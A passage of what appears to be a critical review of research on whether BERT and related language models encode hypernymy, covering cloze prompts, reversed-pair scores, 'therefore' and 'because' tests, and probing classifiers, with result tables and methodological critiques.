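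They do see one sign of real learning in the "My favorite" results. BERT can produce "crime" in this prompt, though its training text can hardly have contained many sentences beginning "My favorite crime is", so it is unlikely to have memorized that exact sentence. A simpler explanation is still possible, because "My favorite" usually precedes the name of a kind of thing, as in "My favorite colour is", and BERT might combine that pattern with a strong association between "embezzlement" and "crime".

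### A harder set of words

The 1,500 harder items come from *SemEval-2018 Task 9* (Camacho-Collados, Delli Bovi and colleagues, 2018), a competition for hypernym-finding systems. Participants had to retrieve suitable hypernyms for a given term from a large body of text, whereas earlier tasks had usually required a yes-or-no decision about a pair of words. Many of the terms are abstract nouns, technical words or names of people and places. Some of the correct hypernyms consist of several vocabulary entries, so BERT couldn't produce them in a single blank.

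Hanna and Mareček took BERT's 15 best answers for each term. One of their measures was precision at five, the share of the top five answers that are correct. The "such as" prompt reached 10.49%, or about one correct answer for every two terms. The best system that learned from example pairs reached 19.03%, and the best system without such examples reached 2.72%. BERT therefore did well for a model not trained for the task, but its absolute score was low.

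They also report that "such as" beat even the best trained system on mean average precision, which they define as the average of precision at 1 through 15. This claim is doubtful. They give BERT a mean average precision of 20.17% and a mean reciprocal rank of 12.65%. (Reciprocal rank is 1 if the first correct answer comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on.) For every other system they list, the reciprocal rank is higher than the average precision. Only 10.49% of BERT's top five answers were correct, so the average could reach 20.17% only if its answers became far better further down the list. The two figures may well be swapped. If so, "such as" scored 12.65%, which still easily beats the untrained systems but falls short of the best trained one, at 19.78%.

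Whichever way one reads those figures, a different prompt, "is a type of", had the best reciprocal rank of BERT's three, at 22.30%, though it had been the worst prompt for everyday nouns. So the best wording for BERT may depend on the set of words and the scoring method.

### Which features of a prompt matter

Jain and Espinosa Anke (2022), in *Distilling Hypernymy Relations from Language Models*, looked at this more systematically. Their task was to arrange the terms of a field, such as food or science, into a hierarchy by finding a hypernym for each term. They compared a set of prompts by F-score, which combines precision P (the share of proposed links that are correct) and recall R (the share of correct links that the model proposes):

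F = 2PR / (P + R)

They also counted how often each wording occurs in BERT's training text.

| Wording between the two terms | Occurrences in training text | Average F-score |
|---|---|---|
| is a | 9,328,426 | 7.4 |
| is a type | 15,085 | 1.0 |
| is a type of | 14,503 | 25.5 |
| is a form of | 9,518 | 22.1 |
| is a kind of | 2,934 | 23.6 |
| is the type of | 809 | 24.2 |
| is one form of | 124 | 17.9 |

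Jain and Espinosa Anke conclude that prompts need to be grammatically complete and should express hypernymy unambiguously. Dropping "of" from "is a type of" reduces the score from 25.5 to 1.0. "Is a" can introduce almost anything, and it scores badly although it is hundreds of times more common than the alternatives. They also conclude that, among prompts that meet both conditions, those most frequent in the training text do best.

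The table supports the last conclusion only weakly. The most frequent of the five clear prompts has the highest score and the rarest has the lowest, but among the other three, the more frequent prompts score lower. For example, "is the type of" occurs 809 times and scores higher than "is a form of", which occurs 9,518 times.

A larger puzzle is that Jain and Espinosa Anke's results show the opposite preference between "is a" and "is a type of" from the one Hanna and Mareček found with the norms. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Hanna and Mareček used everyday nouns with an article, as in "A robin is a ___", a sentence form that often ends in a category. Jain and Espinosa Anke used the terms of a field without an article, as in "physics is a ___", where the next word could easily be "difficult" or "branch". Adding "type of" makes it much clearer what kind of word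 should follow. The good reciprocal rank of "is a type of" on the SemEval terms fits this explanation, but neither study tested it directly.

Jain and Espinosa Anke also tried restricting BERT's choice to the terms of the field. BERT-base then found the right hypernym for 23.0% of the 261 terms in the environment set. Only 29.89% of the terms have a hypernym that fits into a single blank, so BERT answered 60 of the 78 terms it could have got right, or about 77%. This isn't directly comparable with Hanna and Mareček's 30.3%, because the restriction makes the task much easier, as it did with Ravichander and colleagues' nine categories. But the result shows how much a clear prompt and a short list of candidates can raise the same model's score.

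One low score in this study probably comes from an error in matching terms to RoBERTa's vocabulary, rather than from the prompt or the model's knowledge. On terms for equipment, RoBERTa-base found 26.3% of the hypernyms when it could choose from its whole vocabulary and 0.0% when it could choose only from the list of candidates. Removing wrong candidates can't turn a correct first choice into a wrong one if the correct word stays on the list.

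To get round the limit of one vocabulary entry, Jain and Espinosa Anke also had models score whole sentences. They filled "physics is a type of ___" with every other term in turn and kept the sentence with the highest score. For GPT-2, the score of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

score = P(w1) × P(w2 | w1) × P(w3 | w1, w2) × ...

The medium-sized GPT-2 reached an F-score of 26.4 on the environment terms, better than any of the fill-in results, but it did worse than BERT-large on science (31.8 against 37.9). This method can produce hypernyms made of several tokens, but it puts them at a disadvantage because the product tends to shrink as a sentence gets longer.

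These numbers are encouraging for anyone who wants to build a hierarchy of terms. On food and equipment, the best prompts beat the best systems from the original competitions, even though the models had no training for the task.

### What sensitivity to wording shows

Studies by Hanna and Mareček and by Ravichander and colleagues found that BERT's answers depend heavily on the prompt. One possible explanation, which Hanna and Mareček point out, is that a model may do badly on a simple prompt because it isn't responding to the intended question. If so, the score for any one wording is a minimum, and BERT's knowledge may be much greater than "A robin is a ___" shows.

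Ravichander and colleagues conclude instead that knowledge isn't general if it appears with one wording and disappears with another. Mircea and Cheung cite both earlier papers as evidence that such models fail to generalize systematically. That claim is somewhat stronger than Hanna and Mareček's own conclusion. They say that BERT has some knowledge of hypernymy, but that their method can't distinguish understanding from memorized pairs.

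Some of BERT's wrong answers are weak evidence of what it has learned about robins or cities. "A robin is a type of robin" is unhelpful, but it doesn't put robins in the wrong category, and removing that answer often reveals a correct one. "A few, such as Minneapolis" is a reasonable continuation of a sentence that didn't make the task clear.

"Cars are trees" looks much worse because it names a category, and the wrong one. But closed-set scoring compared only nine categories, and BERT's most probable word overall may have been something like "expensive". Ravichander and colleagues report the plural results only for the closed set. If BERT's unrestricted answers were mostly adjectives, the plural failures would resemble "few" more than they now seem to. If they were wrong categories, Ravichander and colleagues' interpretation would be much harder to dispute.

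The idea of hidden knowledge also needs a limit, because it can excuse any failure. With nine categories, a model that guesses at random has a 69% chance of being right at least once in ten independent tries. A researcher who credits BERT with knowing a fact whenever some wording produces it could therefore mistake lucky guesses for knowledge. Hanna and Mareček avoid this mistake by using each prompt for all 863 words, so their 48.3% for "such as" isn't inflated by choosing the best wording for each word. But they don't report which words BERT got right under which prompt, so we can't tell whether all, some or none of the words it got right with "is a" were also right with "such as". Their averages show that accuracy changes with the wording, but only paired scores like Ravichander and colleagues' can show whether the answers for a particular word are stable.

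On balance, the repetition results are good evidence that simple prompts understate what BERT has learned, but not that this knowledge is general. "Robins are birds" is an ordinary English sentence. If BERT gives that answer only when the wording is more favourable, then its category knowledge is at least less available than a person's, even if some of the measured gap comes from articles and common plurals.

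Even a perfect prompt would not settle whether BERT has a hierarchy. "A robin is a ___", "Robins are ___" and "a ___, such as a robin" all supply the specific word and leave the general one blank. A model that had only stored "robin" and "bird" as a pair, without storing which category contains the other, could fill all of those blanks correctly.

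## Reversed pairs in prompts

If a model has learned only that "robin" and "bird" often occur in the same sentence, it should be as likely to put "bird" into "A ___ is a robin" as into "A robin is a ___", because co-occurrence is symmetric. Reversing the pair can therefore distinguish mere association from knowledge of which category contains the other.

Guerin and Chemla (2023), in *It is a Bird Therefore it is a Robin*, turned this idea into a score. They argue that a model could answer the direct question correctly by relying on "collocational cues", meaning words that often appear together, and they knew of no earlier study that had tested the pair in both directions. *Does Pre-training Induce Systematic Inference?* (2021) raises a similar worry that a model could complete "A robin can ___" with "fly" simply because robins and flying are often mentioned together.

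### The reversal score

The score compares the probability of the same word in two places:

σ(robin, bird) = log [ P("bird" | "A robin is a ___") / P("bird" | "A ___ is a robin") ]

In both prompts the model sees "robin" and has to supply "bird", and only the order changes. A positive score means that "bird" is more probable where it belongs. These invented probabilities show how the score behaves:

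| Invented case | "A robin is a ___" | "A ___ is a robin" | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction | 20% | 2% | log 10 = 2.30 |
| No direction | 20% | 20% | log 1 = 0 |
| Wrong direction | 20% | 40% | log 0.5 = −0.69 |
| Right direction, improbable answer | 0.002% | 0.0002% | log 10 = 2.30 |

In the first three cases, "bird" could be the model's top answer to the direct question, so an ordinary cloze test would score them the same. In the fourth, the model would almost never answer "bird", yet its score is as good as in the first, because the score measures direction, not accuracy. *Rethinking Language Models as Symbolic Knowledge Graphs* (2023) uses a stricter rule for relations of this kind, giving credit only when a model accepts the pair in one order and rejects it in the other.

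The ratio also removes the benefit of copying. If BERT fills the blank in "A steamboat is a ___" with "boat" by copying part of the word "steamboat", it can do the same in "A ___ is a steamboat". If copying works equally well in both prompts, the score is zero.

Because BERT's answers depend so much on wording, Guerin and Chemla tried five relation phrases for each pair ("is", "is a subclass of", "is a kind of", "is a sort of" and "is a type of") and four options before each noun ("the", "a", "an" or nothing). To score each wording, they hid both nouns, as in "A ___ is a kind of ___", and multiplied the probability of "robin" in the first blank by the probability of "bird" in the second. For each relation phrase, they kept the determiners with the highest product. They repeated this with the nouns in the opposite order, multiplied the two best products, and chose the relation phrase with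 the highest result.

The two directions can therefore have different determiners, but they always share a relation phrase. Guerin and Chemla imposed this restriction to save computing time. They hid both nouns so that the choice of wording wouldn't depend on how well "robin" and "bird" go together, which is what the score is supposed to measure.

### Small averages and a wide spread

WordNet supplied 110,663 of the pairs. ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge, supplied 49,572, and T-REx, which matches text with facts from a knowledge base, supplied 2,489. The last 1,200 came from BLESS, a test set for word vectors. Its makers had filtered it through crowdsourcing, so it has fewer obscure words.

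Guerin and Chemla tested two sizes of BERT and three related models. Each cell gives the mean score, with the standard deviation in brackets:

| Source of pairs | BERT-base | BERT-large | DistilBERT | ALBERT | ELECTRA-small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 0.38 (3.85) | 0.79 (3.89) | 0.63 (2.56) | 0.63 (3.02) | 0.52 (2.06) |
| T-REx | 1.14 (3.45) | 1.58 (4.00) | 1.03 (2.37) | 0.63 (2.97) | 0.43 (2.14) |
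| ConceptNet | 0.85 (2.76) | 1.07 (3.12) | 0.51 (2.18) | 0.45 (2.76) | 0.51 (1.94) |
| BLESS | 0.68 (3.42) | 1.62 (2.99) | 1.31 (2.05) | 1.09 (1.96) | 1.34 (2.01) |

Every mean is positive, and Guerin and Chemla conclude that the models encode hypernymy better than chance. But the means are small compared with the standard deviations. If the logarithms are natural, BERT-base's mean of 0.38 on WordNet means that the hypernym is typically about one and a half times as probable in the right place as in the wrong one. The hypernym is 69 times as probable in the right place for a pair one standard deviation above that mean, and 32 times as probable in the wrong place for a pair one standard deviation below it.

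On average, the models got 45% of the pairs backwards, while a model that could not tell which way a pair goes would get about 50% backwards. The rate probably differs greatly between common and rare words. If the scores are normally distributed, their means and standard deviations imply that between 40% and 46% of the WordNet pairs are backwards, depending on the model. On BLESS, the same calculation gives 42% for BERT-base and 25% to 29% for the other four models.

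WordNet supplies two thirds of all the pairs, and many of its nouns are as obscure as "imaret". If both words in a pair were rare in a model's training data, its score for that pair is mostly noise, and about half of such pairs will be reversed regardless of what the model has learned about common nouns like "robin".

Names that BERT splits into several pieces add more noise. For a hypernym such as "great ape", Guerin and Chemla used one blank per piece, filled in the piece with the highest probability, and then recalculated the probabilities for the remaining blanks. This only approximates the probability of the whole name. BERT may fill in "great" first in one direction and "ape" first in the other, and the two orders may not give comparable results. The error affects the numerator and the denominator separately, so it doesn't cancel out.

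### "The bird is a robin"

The reversed prompt has a more serious problem. "That bird is a robin" is ordinary English and often true, because it identifies one bird and makes no claim about birds in general.

Guerin and Chemla's determiners include "the", so some of their reversed prompts may have read "The ___ is a robin". "Bird" fits very well there, so a model with perfect knowledge of the hierarchy could give it a very high probability and get a negative score as a result. Guerin and Chemla don't report how often their procedure chose "the", but it probably favours such prompts because it looks for wordings in which "bird" is likely to come first.

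BERT does put categories before "is a robin" when the sentence calls for one. In Hanna and Mareček's tests, it predicted the expected category more often for "My favorite ___ is a robin" than for "A robin is a ___", at least when they let it repeat the given word. So a high probability for "bird" before "is a robin" can be a sign of competence.

"The bird is a robin" can be true of a particular bird, but "The bird is a kind of robin" is wrong, so it would help to score each relation phrase separately. "Every ___ is a robin" would also make a cleaner test because it rules out the reading about one particular bird, although BERT's insensitivity to "not" gives some reason to doubt that it would respond to "every".

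A second bias has the opposite effect and raises the models' scores. Category words such as "bird" may be more common after "is a" than before it, whatever the other noun is. Suppose that with both nouns hidden, "bird" has a probability of 0.3% in the second blank and 0.1% in the first. Position alone would then add log 3, or 1.10, to the score, which is higher than three of BERT-base's four mean scores. The score σ doesn't correct for either bias.

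### A score corrected for common words

In an appendix, Guerin and Chemla report a second score, σ′, that avoids the bias from position by always putting the blank at the end. It compares "bird" in "A robin is a ___" with "robin" in "A bird is a ___". This introduces another bias, because "bird" is a more common word than "robin" and will tend to score higher for that reason. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that the hypernyms in WordNet pairs are on average about three times as frequent as their hyponyms.

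Human word associations are also lopsided. Zhang, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *Circles are like Ellipses, or Ellipses are like Circles?*, used three datasets in which volunteers saw a word and gave the first other word that came to mind. For each pair of words, they calculated the difference between the log probabilities of each word evoking the other. The average difference for "is a" pairs was between 31.59 and 47.77, with the specific word evoking the general one far more readily than the reverse. For antonyms, it was between 0.01 and 1.27. An association can therefore be stronger in one direction even for someone who has never thought about which category contains which.

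The second score subtracts the advantage that "bird" has when the other noun is hidden:

σ′ = log [ P("bird" | "A robin is a ___") / P("robin" | "A bird is a ___") ] − log [ P("bird" at the end, other noun hidden) / P("robin" at the end, other noun hidden) ]

Suppose "bird" has a probability of 20% after "A robin is a", and "robin" has a probability of 1% after "A bird is a". The first ratio is 20. If "bird" is 20 times as probable as "robin" when the other noun is hidden, the second ratio is also 20, and σ′ is zero. We should expect this if the order of the nouns makes no difference to the model, because by Bayes' theorem the ratio of P(bird | robin) to P(robin | bird) then equals the ratio of P(bird) to P(robin).

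With this correction, BERT-base's mean on WordNet rises from 0.38 to 1.13, and its mean on BLESS falls from 0.68 to 0.11. With 1,200 pairs and a standard deviation of 3.26, a mean of 0.11 can't be distinguished from zero. The other models also do less well on BLESS, where the bell-curve estimate of their backward pairs rises from 25%–29% to 39%–42%. Part of their apparent success with familiar words may therefore have come from the position of category words in general.

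All 20 means of σ′ are still positive. The ambiguity of the reversed sentence can't explain this, because it lowers σ′ by making "robin" a natural answer to "The bird is a ___". The models therefore seem to carry some information about direction, at least on average.

### Order in the training text

That information need not amount to a hierarchy, because real text is not perfectly symmetric. A count of shared sentences ignores which word came first, but a language model's input preserves that order. *On the Distinctive Co-occurrence Characteristics of Antonymy* (Cao, Yamada and Tokunaga, 2025) examines the order of related words in 17.7 million sentences of American English. It includes 11,664 pairs of nouns from WordNet in which one is a hypernym of the other, at most two steps away. About 75% of these pairs occurred in the same sentence significantly more often than chance would predict,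 compared with 36% of unrelated noun pairs.

Among the hypernym pairs that did so, 93% had a preferred order, but Cao and colleagues found no clear overall tendency for the general word to come first or second.

A model that had stored the usual order of each pair, but not what the order meant, would score high on some pairs and low on others, with an average close to zero. BERT-base's WordNet scores roughly fit this pattern, with a mean of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 3.85, but the resemblance is only suggestive. Testing this explanation would require checking whether the pairs with negative scores are the ones whose hypernym usually comes first in BERT's training text.

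Stored phrases could also produce the small positive average. A model that has stored "a robin is a bird" as a string of words has the right order for that pair, even without a general rule for new pairs. Reversing the pairs can detect a model that stores them without an order, but not one that stores them in order.

The 45% figure for backwards pairs is therefore an unreliable estimate of what the models have got wrong. The objection to the direct question stands regardless of these numbers. Other researchers have since reversed pairs without a blank in the subject position. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) used trained classifiers, and *Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs* (Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka, 2026) used questions to larger models.

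### "Therefore" and "because"

Guerin and Chemla's second experiment tests whether a model's treatment of logical words such as "therefore" agrees with its own category knowledge. A model trained only on text can't look at a robin, and Guerin and Chemla think it unfair to judge its grasp of meaning by facts about the world. But its inferences could still be consistent with one another. If it treats robins as a kind of bird, it should prefer "It's a robin, therefore it's a bird" to the reverse. A model that wrongly treats birds as a kind of robin would still be consistent if it preferred "It's a bird, therefore it's a robin".

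This time the nouns stay visible and the blank is between the two statements, as in "It's a robin ___ it's a bird". A word's score is the log of the ratio of its probability in this prompt to its probability in the reversed prompt, "It's a bird ___ it's a robin". The score should be positive for "therefore" and negative for "because", since being a robin is the reason for being a bird. Guerin and Chemla tested seven words of the "therefore" type, including "thus", "so" and "hence", and five of the "because" type, including "since" and "considering".

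These are the average scores over all pairs, with "therefore" before the slash and "because" after it:

| Model | WordNet | T-REx | ConceptNet | BLESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.13 / 0.22 | 0.12 / 0.26 | 0.07 / 0.20 | 0.30 / 0.32 |
| BERT-large | 0.07 / 0.21 | 0.16 / 0.25 | 0.02 / 0.16 | 0.25 / −0.26 |
| DistilBERT | −0.06 / −0.11 | −0.07 / −0.18 | 0.08 / 0.09 | 0.31 / 0.29 |
| ALBERT | 0.00 / 0.10 | 0.09 / 0.13 | −0.02 / 0.10 | −0.17 / −0.13 |
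| ELECTRA-small | 0.13 / −0.02 | 0.12 / 0.00 | 0.00 / −0.09 | 0.23 / −0.50 |

BERT-base's scores for "because" are positive on all four sources, which means the model favors "because" in the order that suits "therefore". It favors that order more strongly for "because" than for "therefore" itself. The effect is small, since a score of 0.22 makes "because" only about 25% more probable in "It's a robin ___ it's a bird" than in the reverse.

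Guerin and Chemla describe this as a reversed meaning for "because" and extend the claim to the whole group of similar words, which they say mostly get positive scores. But of BERT-base's 20 scores for the five words, only nine are positive, while nine are negative and two are zero. "Seeing" is negative on all four sources, as it should be. Several of these words are also poorly suited to the test, because "since" often refers to time and "for" is usually a preposition.

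The paper tests consistency by comparing the pairs with the highest 5% and lowest 5% of reversal scores. A consistent model would favor "therefore" in the usual direction for the highest pairs and in the opposite direction for the lowest, and "because" would do the reverse. On WordNet, BERT-base's scores for the "therefore" group were positive for the highest pairs and smaller, though not always negative, for the lowest. The "because" group showed much the same pattern instead of the opposite one.

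A statistical model of both sizes of BERT gave the same result. Guerin and Chemla tested whether the two groups of words differed in how their scores changed from the lowest pairs to the highest, and never found a significant difference in the expected direction. They left out BLESS, whose top 5% is only 60 pairs.

This part of the experiment uses the reversal score, so it has the same problems as the score. A pair may be among the lowest 5% because "The bird is a robin" is a natural sentence, rather than because BERT treats birds as a kind of robin. In that case, BERT has no mistaken belief for "therefore" to be consistent with, and we shouldn't expect the preference to flip. The averages over all pairs don't use the reversal score, so they avoid this weakness.

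Guerin and Chemla considered two explanations for BERT's behaviour with "because". One is that BERT saw the word too rarely to learn it, but in a frequency list "because" is about a hundred times as common as "therefore" or "thus". The other is that people don't use "because" as the converse of "therefore" either. "This is a bird, because it is a robin" is close to a tautology, so people seldom have a reason to say it. "This is a robin, because it is a bird" could help someone decide whether an animal is a robin or an orangutan. If English speakers tend to use "because" in the second way, BERT has learned the word correctly, and the assumption that it expresses a strict logical relation is wrong.

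They admit that this doesn't explain "therefore", since "This is a robin, therefore it is a bird" is just as uninformative. Perhaps people use "therefore" to spell out obvious inferences, as in a logic textbook, but expect "because" to introduce a reason the listener doesn't already have. Counting the uses of both words in the training text, as Guerin and Chemla suggest, would help settle this, as would asking people to fill in the same blanks.

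Until then, the result for BERT-base is better evidence that "because" doesn't work as a logical connective in these sentences than that BERT handles the word incorrectly. The result also doesn't hold for all models that learn by filling blanks. With ELECTRA-small, "because" scores negative on three of the four sources and zero on the other, and "therefore" never scores negative.

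## Classifiers trained on word vectors and tested on new words

A probe takes BERT's word vectors directly, so its score doesn't depend on how well a prompt suits BERT. Ravichander and colleagues trained one on the nouns from their 576 prompts to test whether BERT's category knowledge extends to new words, the second of their two requirements for systematic knowledge.

### From two vectors to a yes or no

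The classifier's input x combines BERT's vectors for the candidate hyponym (w1) and the candidate hypernym (w2), each taken from its own Wikipedia sentence. The symbol ∘ stands for the element-wise product:

x = [w1, w2, w2 − w1, w1 ∘ w2]

output = softmax(W · ReLU(dropout(h(x))))

The layer h turns x into 300 numbers, each a weighted sum of the entries in x. During training, dropout sets a random fifth of these numbers to zero so that the network doesn't rely on just a few of them. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, W combines the results into two scores, and softmax turns these into the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

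If each vector has 768 entries, as in BERT-base, then h has more than 900,000 adjustable weights. The training sets had only about 5,900 to 7,900 examples. h could memorize that many, so its accuracy is informative only on pairs it wasn't trained on.

### Keeping the classifier from memorizing

Testing a classifier on new word pairs does not prevent it from memorizing which words, such as "animal", are usually hypernyms. Omer Levy and colleagues warned about such "prototypical hypernyms" in 2015.

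Ravichander and colleagues guarded against this partly through their choice of false pairs. They sorted their categories into animals, plants and objects, and made each false pair with a wrong category from the same group. For example, "skyscraper" goes with "building" in a true pair and might go with "vehicle" in a false one. Each category word appears in both true and false pairs, and the similarity between the two words is a weaker clue to whether a pair is true. They then used their hypernym-only classifier to check for remaining clues of this kind.

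Another safeguard, proposed by John Hewitt and Percy Liang in 2019, is to give the words random labels. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, explains that each word keeps the same arbitrary label throughout, so a classifier can learn the labels only by memorizing them. The difference between its accuracy on the real task and on this control task, called selectivity, indicates how much of its success comes from the vectors. The study also points out that memorized labels don't help a classifier when none of the test words appeared in training.

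Many experiments don't separate words in this way. Klubička and Kelleher (2023), in *Probing Taxonomic and Thematic Embeddings for Taxonomic Information*, trained a probe to decide which word of a true pair is the hypernym. They used static embeddings and direct hypernym pairs from WordNet. The probe's AUC was 0.92 with word2vec and 0.93 with GloVe. (AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

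The test pairs were new, but the researchers don't mention keeping words from the training pairs out of the test pairs, so "bird" could have appeared with "robin" in training and with "canary" in the test. They included each pair in both orders, which stopped the probe from learning that the hypernym always comes second, but it could still learn that "bird" is usually the hypernym in either position.

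### Familiar and unfamiliar categories

Ravichander and colleagues compared two kinds of split. In the condition they call "seen", the hypernyms in the test also occurred in training, but the hyponyms were new. In the "unseen" condition, both words were new. (Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, describe the seen condition the other way round, with familiar hyponyms and new hypernyms.)

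Half of the pairs were true, so guessing gives 50%. The static results are the best among word2vec, GloVe and fastText:

| Classifier input | Seen: only the hyponym is new | Unseen: both words are new |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, both words | 92.81% | 58.48% |
| BERT, hypernym only | 48.36% | 47.48% |
| Static embeddings, both words | 62.46% | 58.15% |
| Static embeddings, hypernym only | 56.32% | 56.09% |

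BERT's hypernym-only classifier does no better than chance, so prototypical hypernyms can't explain the 92.81%. The classifier that reached that score must be using the hyponym's vector. But it could do this without learning what hypernymy is. If its training pairs included "bird" with "robin" and "sparrow", it could accept "canary" and "bird" because the vector for "canary" resembles those for "robin" and "sparrow". It would then have learned a separate rule for each category. If "bird" was not in the training pairs, the classifier has no known birds to compare "canary" with, so it needs a more general rule about how a category word relates to its members.

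The seen result is still good evidence that BERT's vectors group members of a category together, including members the classifier was not trained on. Some of this grouping may come from the sentences, because BERT's vector for "canary" also reflects the words around it. A sentence about nests and feathers could reveal the category even if BERT had learned little about canaries.

BERT's 30-point lead over static embeddings also comes partly from the training data. Each pair appears in several training sentences. BERT produces different vectors for the pair in each sentence, but a static embedding produces the same ones, so the static classifier gets far fewer distinct examples. The static classifier also seems to miss information that the vectors contain. Cosine similarity with word2vec puts 60.59% of these nouns in the right category out of nine, and choosing between the right category and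 a single wrong one would be easier. Yet the static classifier scores only 62.46% on yes-or-no questions. A low score can therefore result from a poor classifier or too little training data.

### Why the unseen score is so low

Ravichander and colleagues conclude from the unseen condition that BERT's vectors contain no systematic hypernymy function that this kind of classifier can discover. Limisiewicz and Mareček, whose own probe gave better results, cite the same paper as showing that BERT can be successfully probed for hypernymy. The paper's results support that description in the seen condition but contradict it in the unseen condition.

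The unseen condition is a very hard test, however, because the 576 prompts contain only nine category words. Setting some aside for testing leaves at most eight for training, and probably about six. The training data repeats these words thousands of times in different sentences, but it still has very few examples of what makes one word a more general term for another. The result is good evidence that a classifier can't learn the relation from so few categories, but weaker evidence that BERT's vectors don't contain it.

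The errors suggest that the classifier had no useful rule for new categories. Ravichander and colleagues report that 79.4% of the probes' errors were false pairs accepted as true. If this figure holds for BERT in the unseen condition, the classifier accepted most pairs of both kinds, about 83% of the true ones and 66% of the false ones.

The way a probe combines the vectors may also matter. Cao and colleagues object to joining vectors end to end, because this creates a space of word pairs that differs from BERT's own space of words. They prefer a bilinear function, which scores a pair as follows:

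score = w1ᵀ M w2

M is a table of learned weights, one for every pairing of an entry in w1 with an entry in w2. The element-wise product in Ravichander and colleagues' probe multiplies only matching entries, such as the fifth entry of each vector. Their hidden layer could in principle learn other combinations, but only with enough examples.

### WordNet as a set of distances

In *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, Limisiewicz and Mareček (2021) asked whether the layout of BERT's vectors matches the shape of WordNet's hierarchy. They adapted John Hewitt and Christopher Manning's method for finding grammatical structure, which is to search for a transformation of the vectors that makes the distance between two words match the number of links between them in a tree.

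Their version first rotates the vectors with a matrix V and then multiplies each dimension by its own weight, taken from a list d. For the vectors a and b of two words, the predictions are:

tree distance between the words = |d ∘ Vᵀ(a − b)|²

depth of the first word = |d ∘ Vᵀa|²

Depth is the number of links from a word up to the top of the tree. Together, depth and distance determine the hierarchy, because one word is above another exactly when the distance between them equals their difference in depth. For example, a small tree might have "robin" and "sparrow" under "bird", and "bird" under "animal". "Robin" is two links from both "sparrow" and "animal", but it is at the same depth as "sparrow" and two levels below "animal", so "animal" is above it and "sparrow" is not.

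They trained the probe on BERT-large with nouns and verbs from ordinary English sentences, and measured how well the predicted order of depths and distances matched WordNet's. The rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, was 0.882 for depth and 0.803 for distance. Without the rotation, the correlations were 0.572 for depth and 0.560 for distance.

Most of the weights in d shrank to zero, and the number that remained shows how many dimensions the probe needs. It needed only 19 of BERT-large's 1,024 dimensions for depth and 263 for distance. With the number reduced further to 52, the probe still reached 0.737 for distance. In most layers, the dimensions used for WordNet didn't overlap with those used for grammatical structure, so the probe was probably not relying only on the grammar of the sentence.

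These correlations are impressive for such a simple probe, but they don't show that it would work on new words. Limisiewicz and Mareček tested the probe on held-out sentences, but they don't describe holding out any words. They looked each word up in WordNet by its dictionary form, so a common noun such as "house" has the same depth every time it occurs. The probe could learn this depth in training and repeat it in the test.

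When trained on random trees as a control, the probe reached only 0.136 for depth and 0.220 for distance, even on its training data. This makes it unlikely that the probe memorized whole sentences. But each sentence probably had its own random tree, so a word such as "house" would have had a different depth in each one. Memorizing words would then not have helped with the random trees, although it could help with WordNet. Hewitt and Liang's control, in which a word keeps the same random label throughout, would have been a better check.

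The depth score also mixes nouns with verbs. WordNet's verb hierarchies are much shallower than its noun hierarchies, so a probe could get part of the order right just by telling nouns from verbs. Scores for nouns alone would show how much this matters.

Finally, both words in each pair came from the same sentence. Cao and colleagues point out that the result may not hold for words from different sentences, whose contexts can differ greatly. Ravichander and colleagues' classifier had to compare words from different sentences, which may be one reason it did so much worse. Cao and colleagues also write that about twenty dimensions are enough for both measures, but this is true only of depth.

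### Rebuilding a hierarchy from new concepts

Aspillaga, Mendoza and Soto (2021), in *Inspecting the concept knowledge graph encoded by modern language models*, tested a classifier on new words after training it on far more varied data. They took their sentences from a version of WordNet's definitions that marks the intended sense of each word, which gave them 34,371 concepts and 230,215 hypernym relations. They put 70% of the concepts in the training set and divided the rest between validation and testing, with no concept or word in more than one set. Where possible, each concept appeared equally often as hyponym and hypernym, so that the classifier would gain little from learning which words are typical hypernyms.

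For each true pair, such as "poodle" and "dog", they drew a third concept from an unrelated part of WordNet. Three concepts make six ordered pairs, only one of which is true. The false ones include the reversed pair, "dog" as a kind of "poodle". The classifier shrinks both vectors, then joins them and passes the result through a layer of 384 units. When they replaced the models' vectors with random ones, accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should if the training and test sets share no words.

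The table gives the F-score for pairs in the larger version of each model, along with the result of a second test that rebuilds part of the hierarchy:

| Model | F-score on pairs | Edits needed to correct the tree |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.768 | 59 |
| GloVe | 0.788 | 58 |
| GPT-2 | 0.795 | 55 |
| T5 | 0.815 | 56 |
| BERT | 0.818 | 49 |
| XLNet | 0.821 | 50 |
| RoBERTa | 0.822 | 55 |
| ALBERT | 0.823 | 51 |
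| ELMo | 0.831 | 53 |

These scores are much better than the 58.48% in Ravichander and colleagues' unseen condition, although both words are new here too. A likely reason is the larger variety of hypernyms in training. The false pairs are also easier. Four of the five contain a concept from an unrelated part of WordNet, so the classifier can often reject them because the two words are barely related. Ravichander and colleagues' false pairs, such as "skyscraper" and "vehicle", are harder to reject this way.

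A classifier that recognized related words but ignored their order would accept the true pair and the reversed one, and reject the other four. Aspillaga and colleagues gave the true pair five times the weight of each false one during training. If the F-score uses the same weights, this classifier would score 0.909, higher than any of the models did. If the F-score counts all six pairs equally, the classifier would score only 0.667, and BERT's higher score would mean that it often gets the order right. They describe their setup as balanced, which suggests that the F-score is weighted, but the F-score alone isn't enough to determine how much information about direction the vectors contain. Studies from 2022 and 2026 tested direction and transitivity separately.

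BERT leads GloVe by only three points, so static embeddings evidently contain most of what this test measures. Some of that lead may even come from where words appear in the sentences, since a general word such as "dog" often comes near the start of a definition, and BERT's vectors can reflect that position.

To rebuild a hierarchy, Aspillaga and colleagues chose 46 concepts that the classifier had not seen and whose relations people would easily recognize. They ran the classifier on every ordered pair and used its outputs to estimate, in two ways, how close each concept was to being another's direct parent. The first used only the classifier's confidence, because all the models recognized close relations more reliably than distant ones. The second also used the overlap between the two concepts' ancestors and descendants, since a parent and child share most of their ancestors and all of the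 child's descendants. An algorithm then chose one parent for every concept except the root, forming the tree with the smallest total distance.

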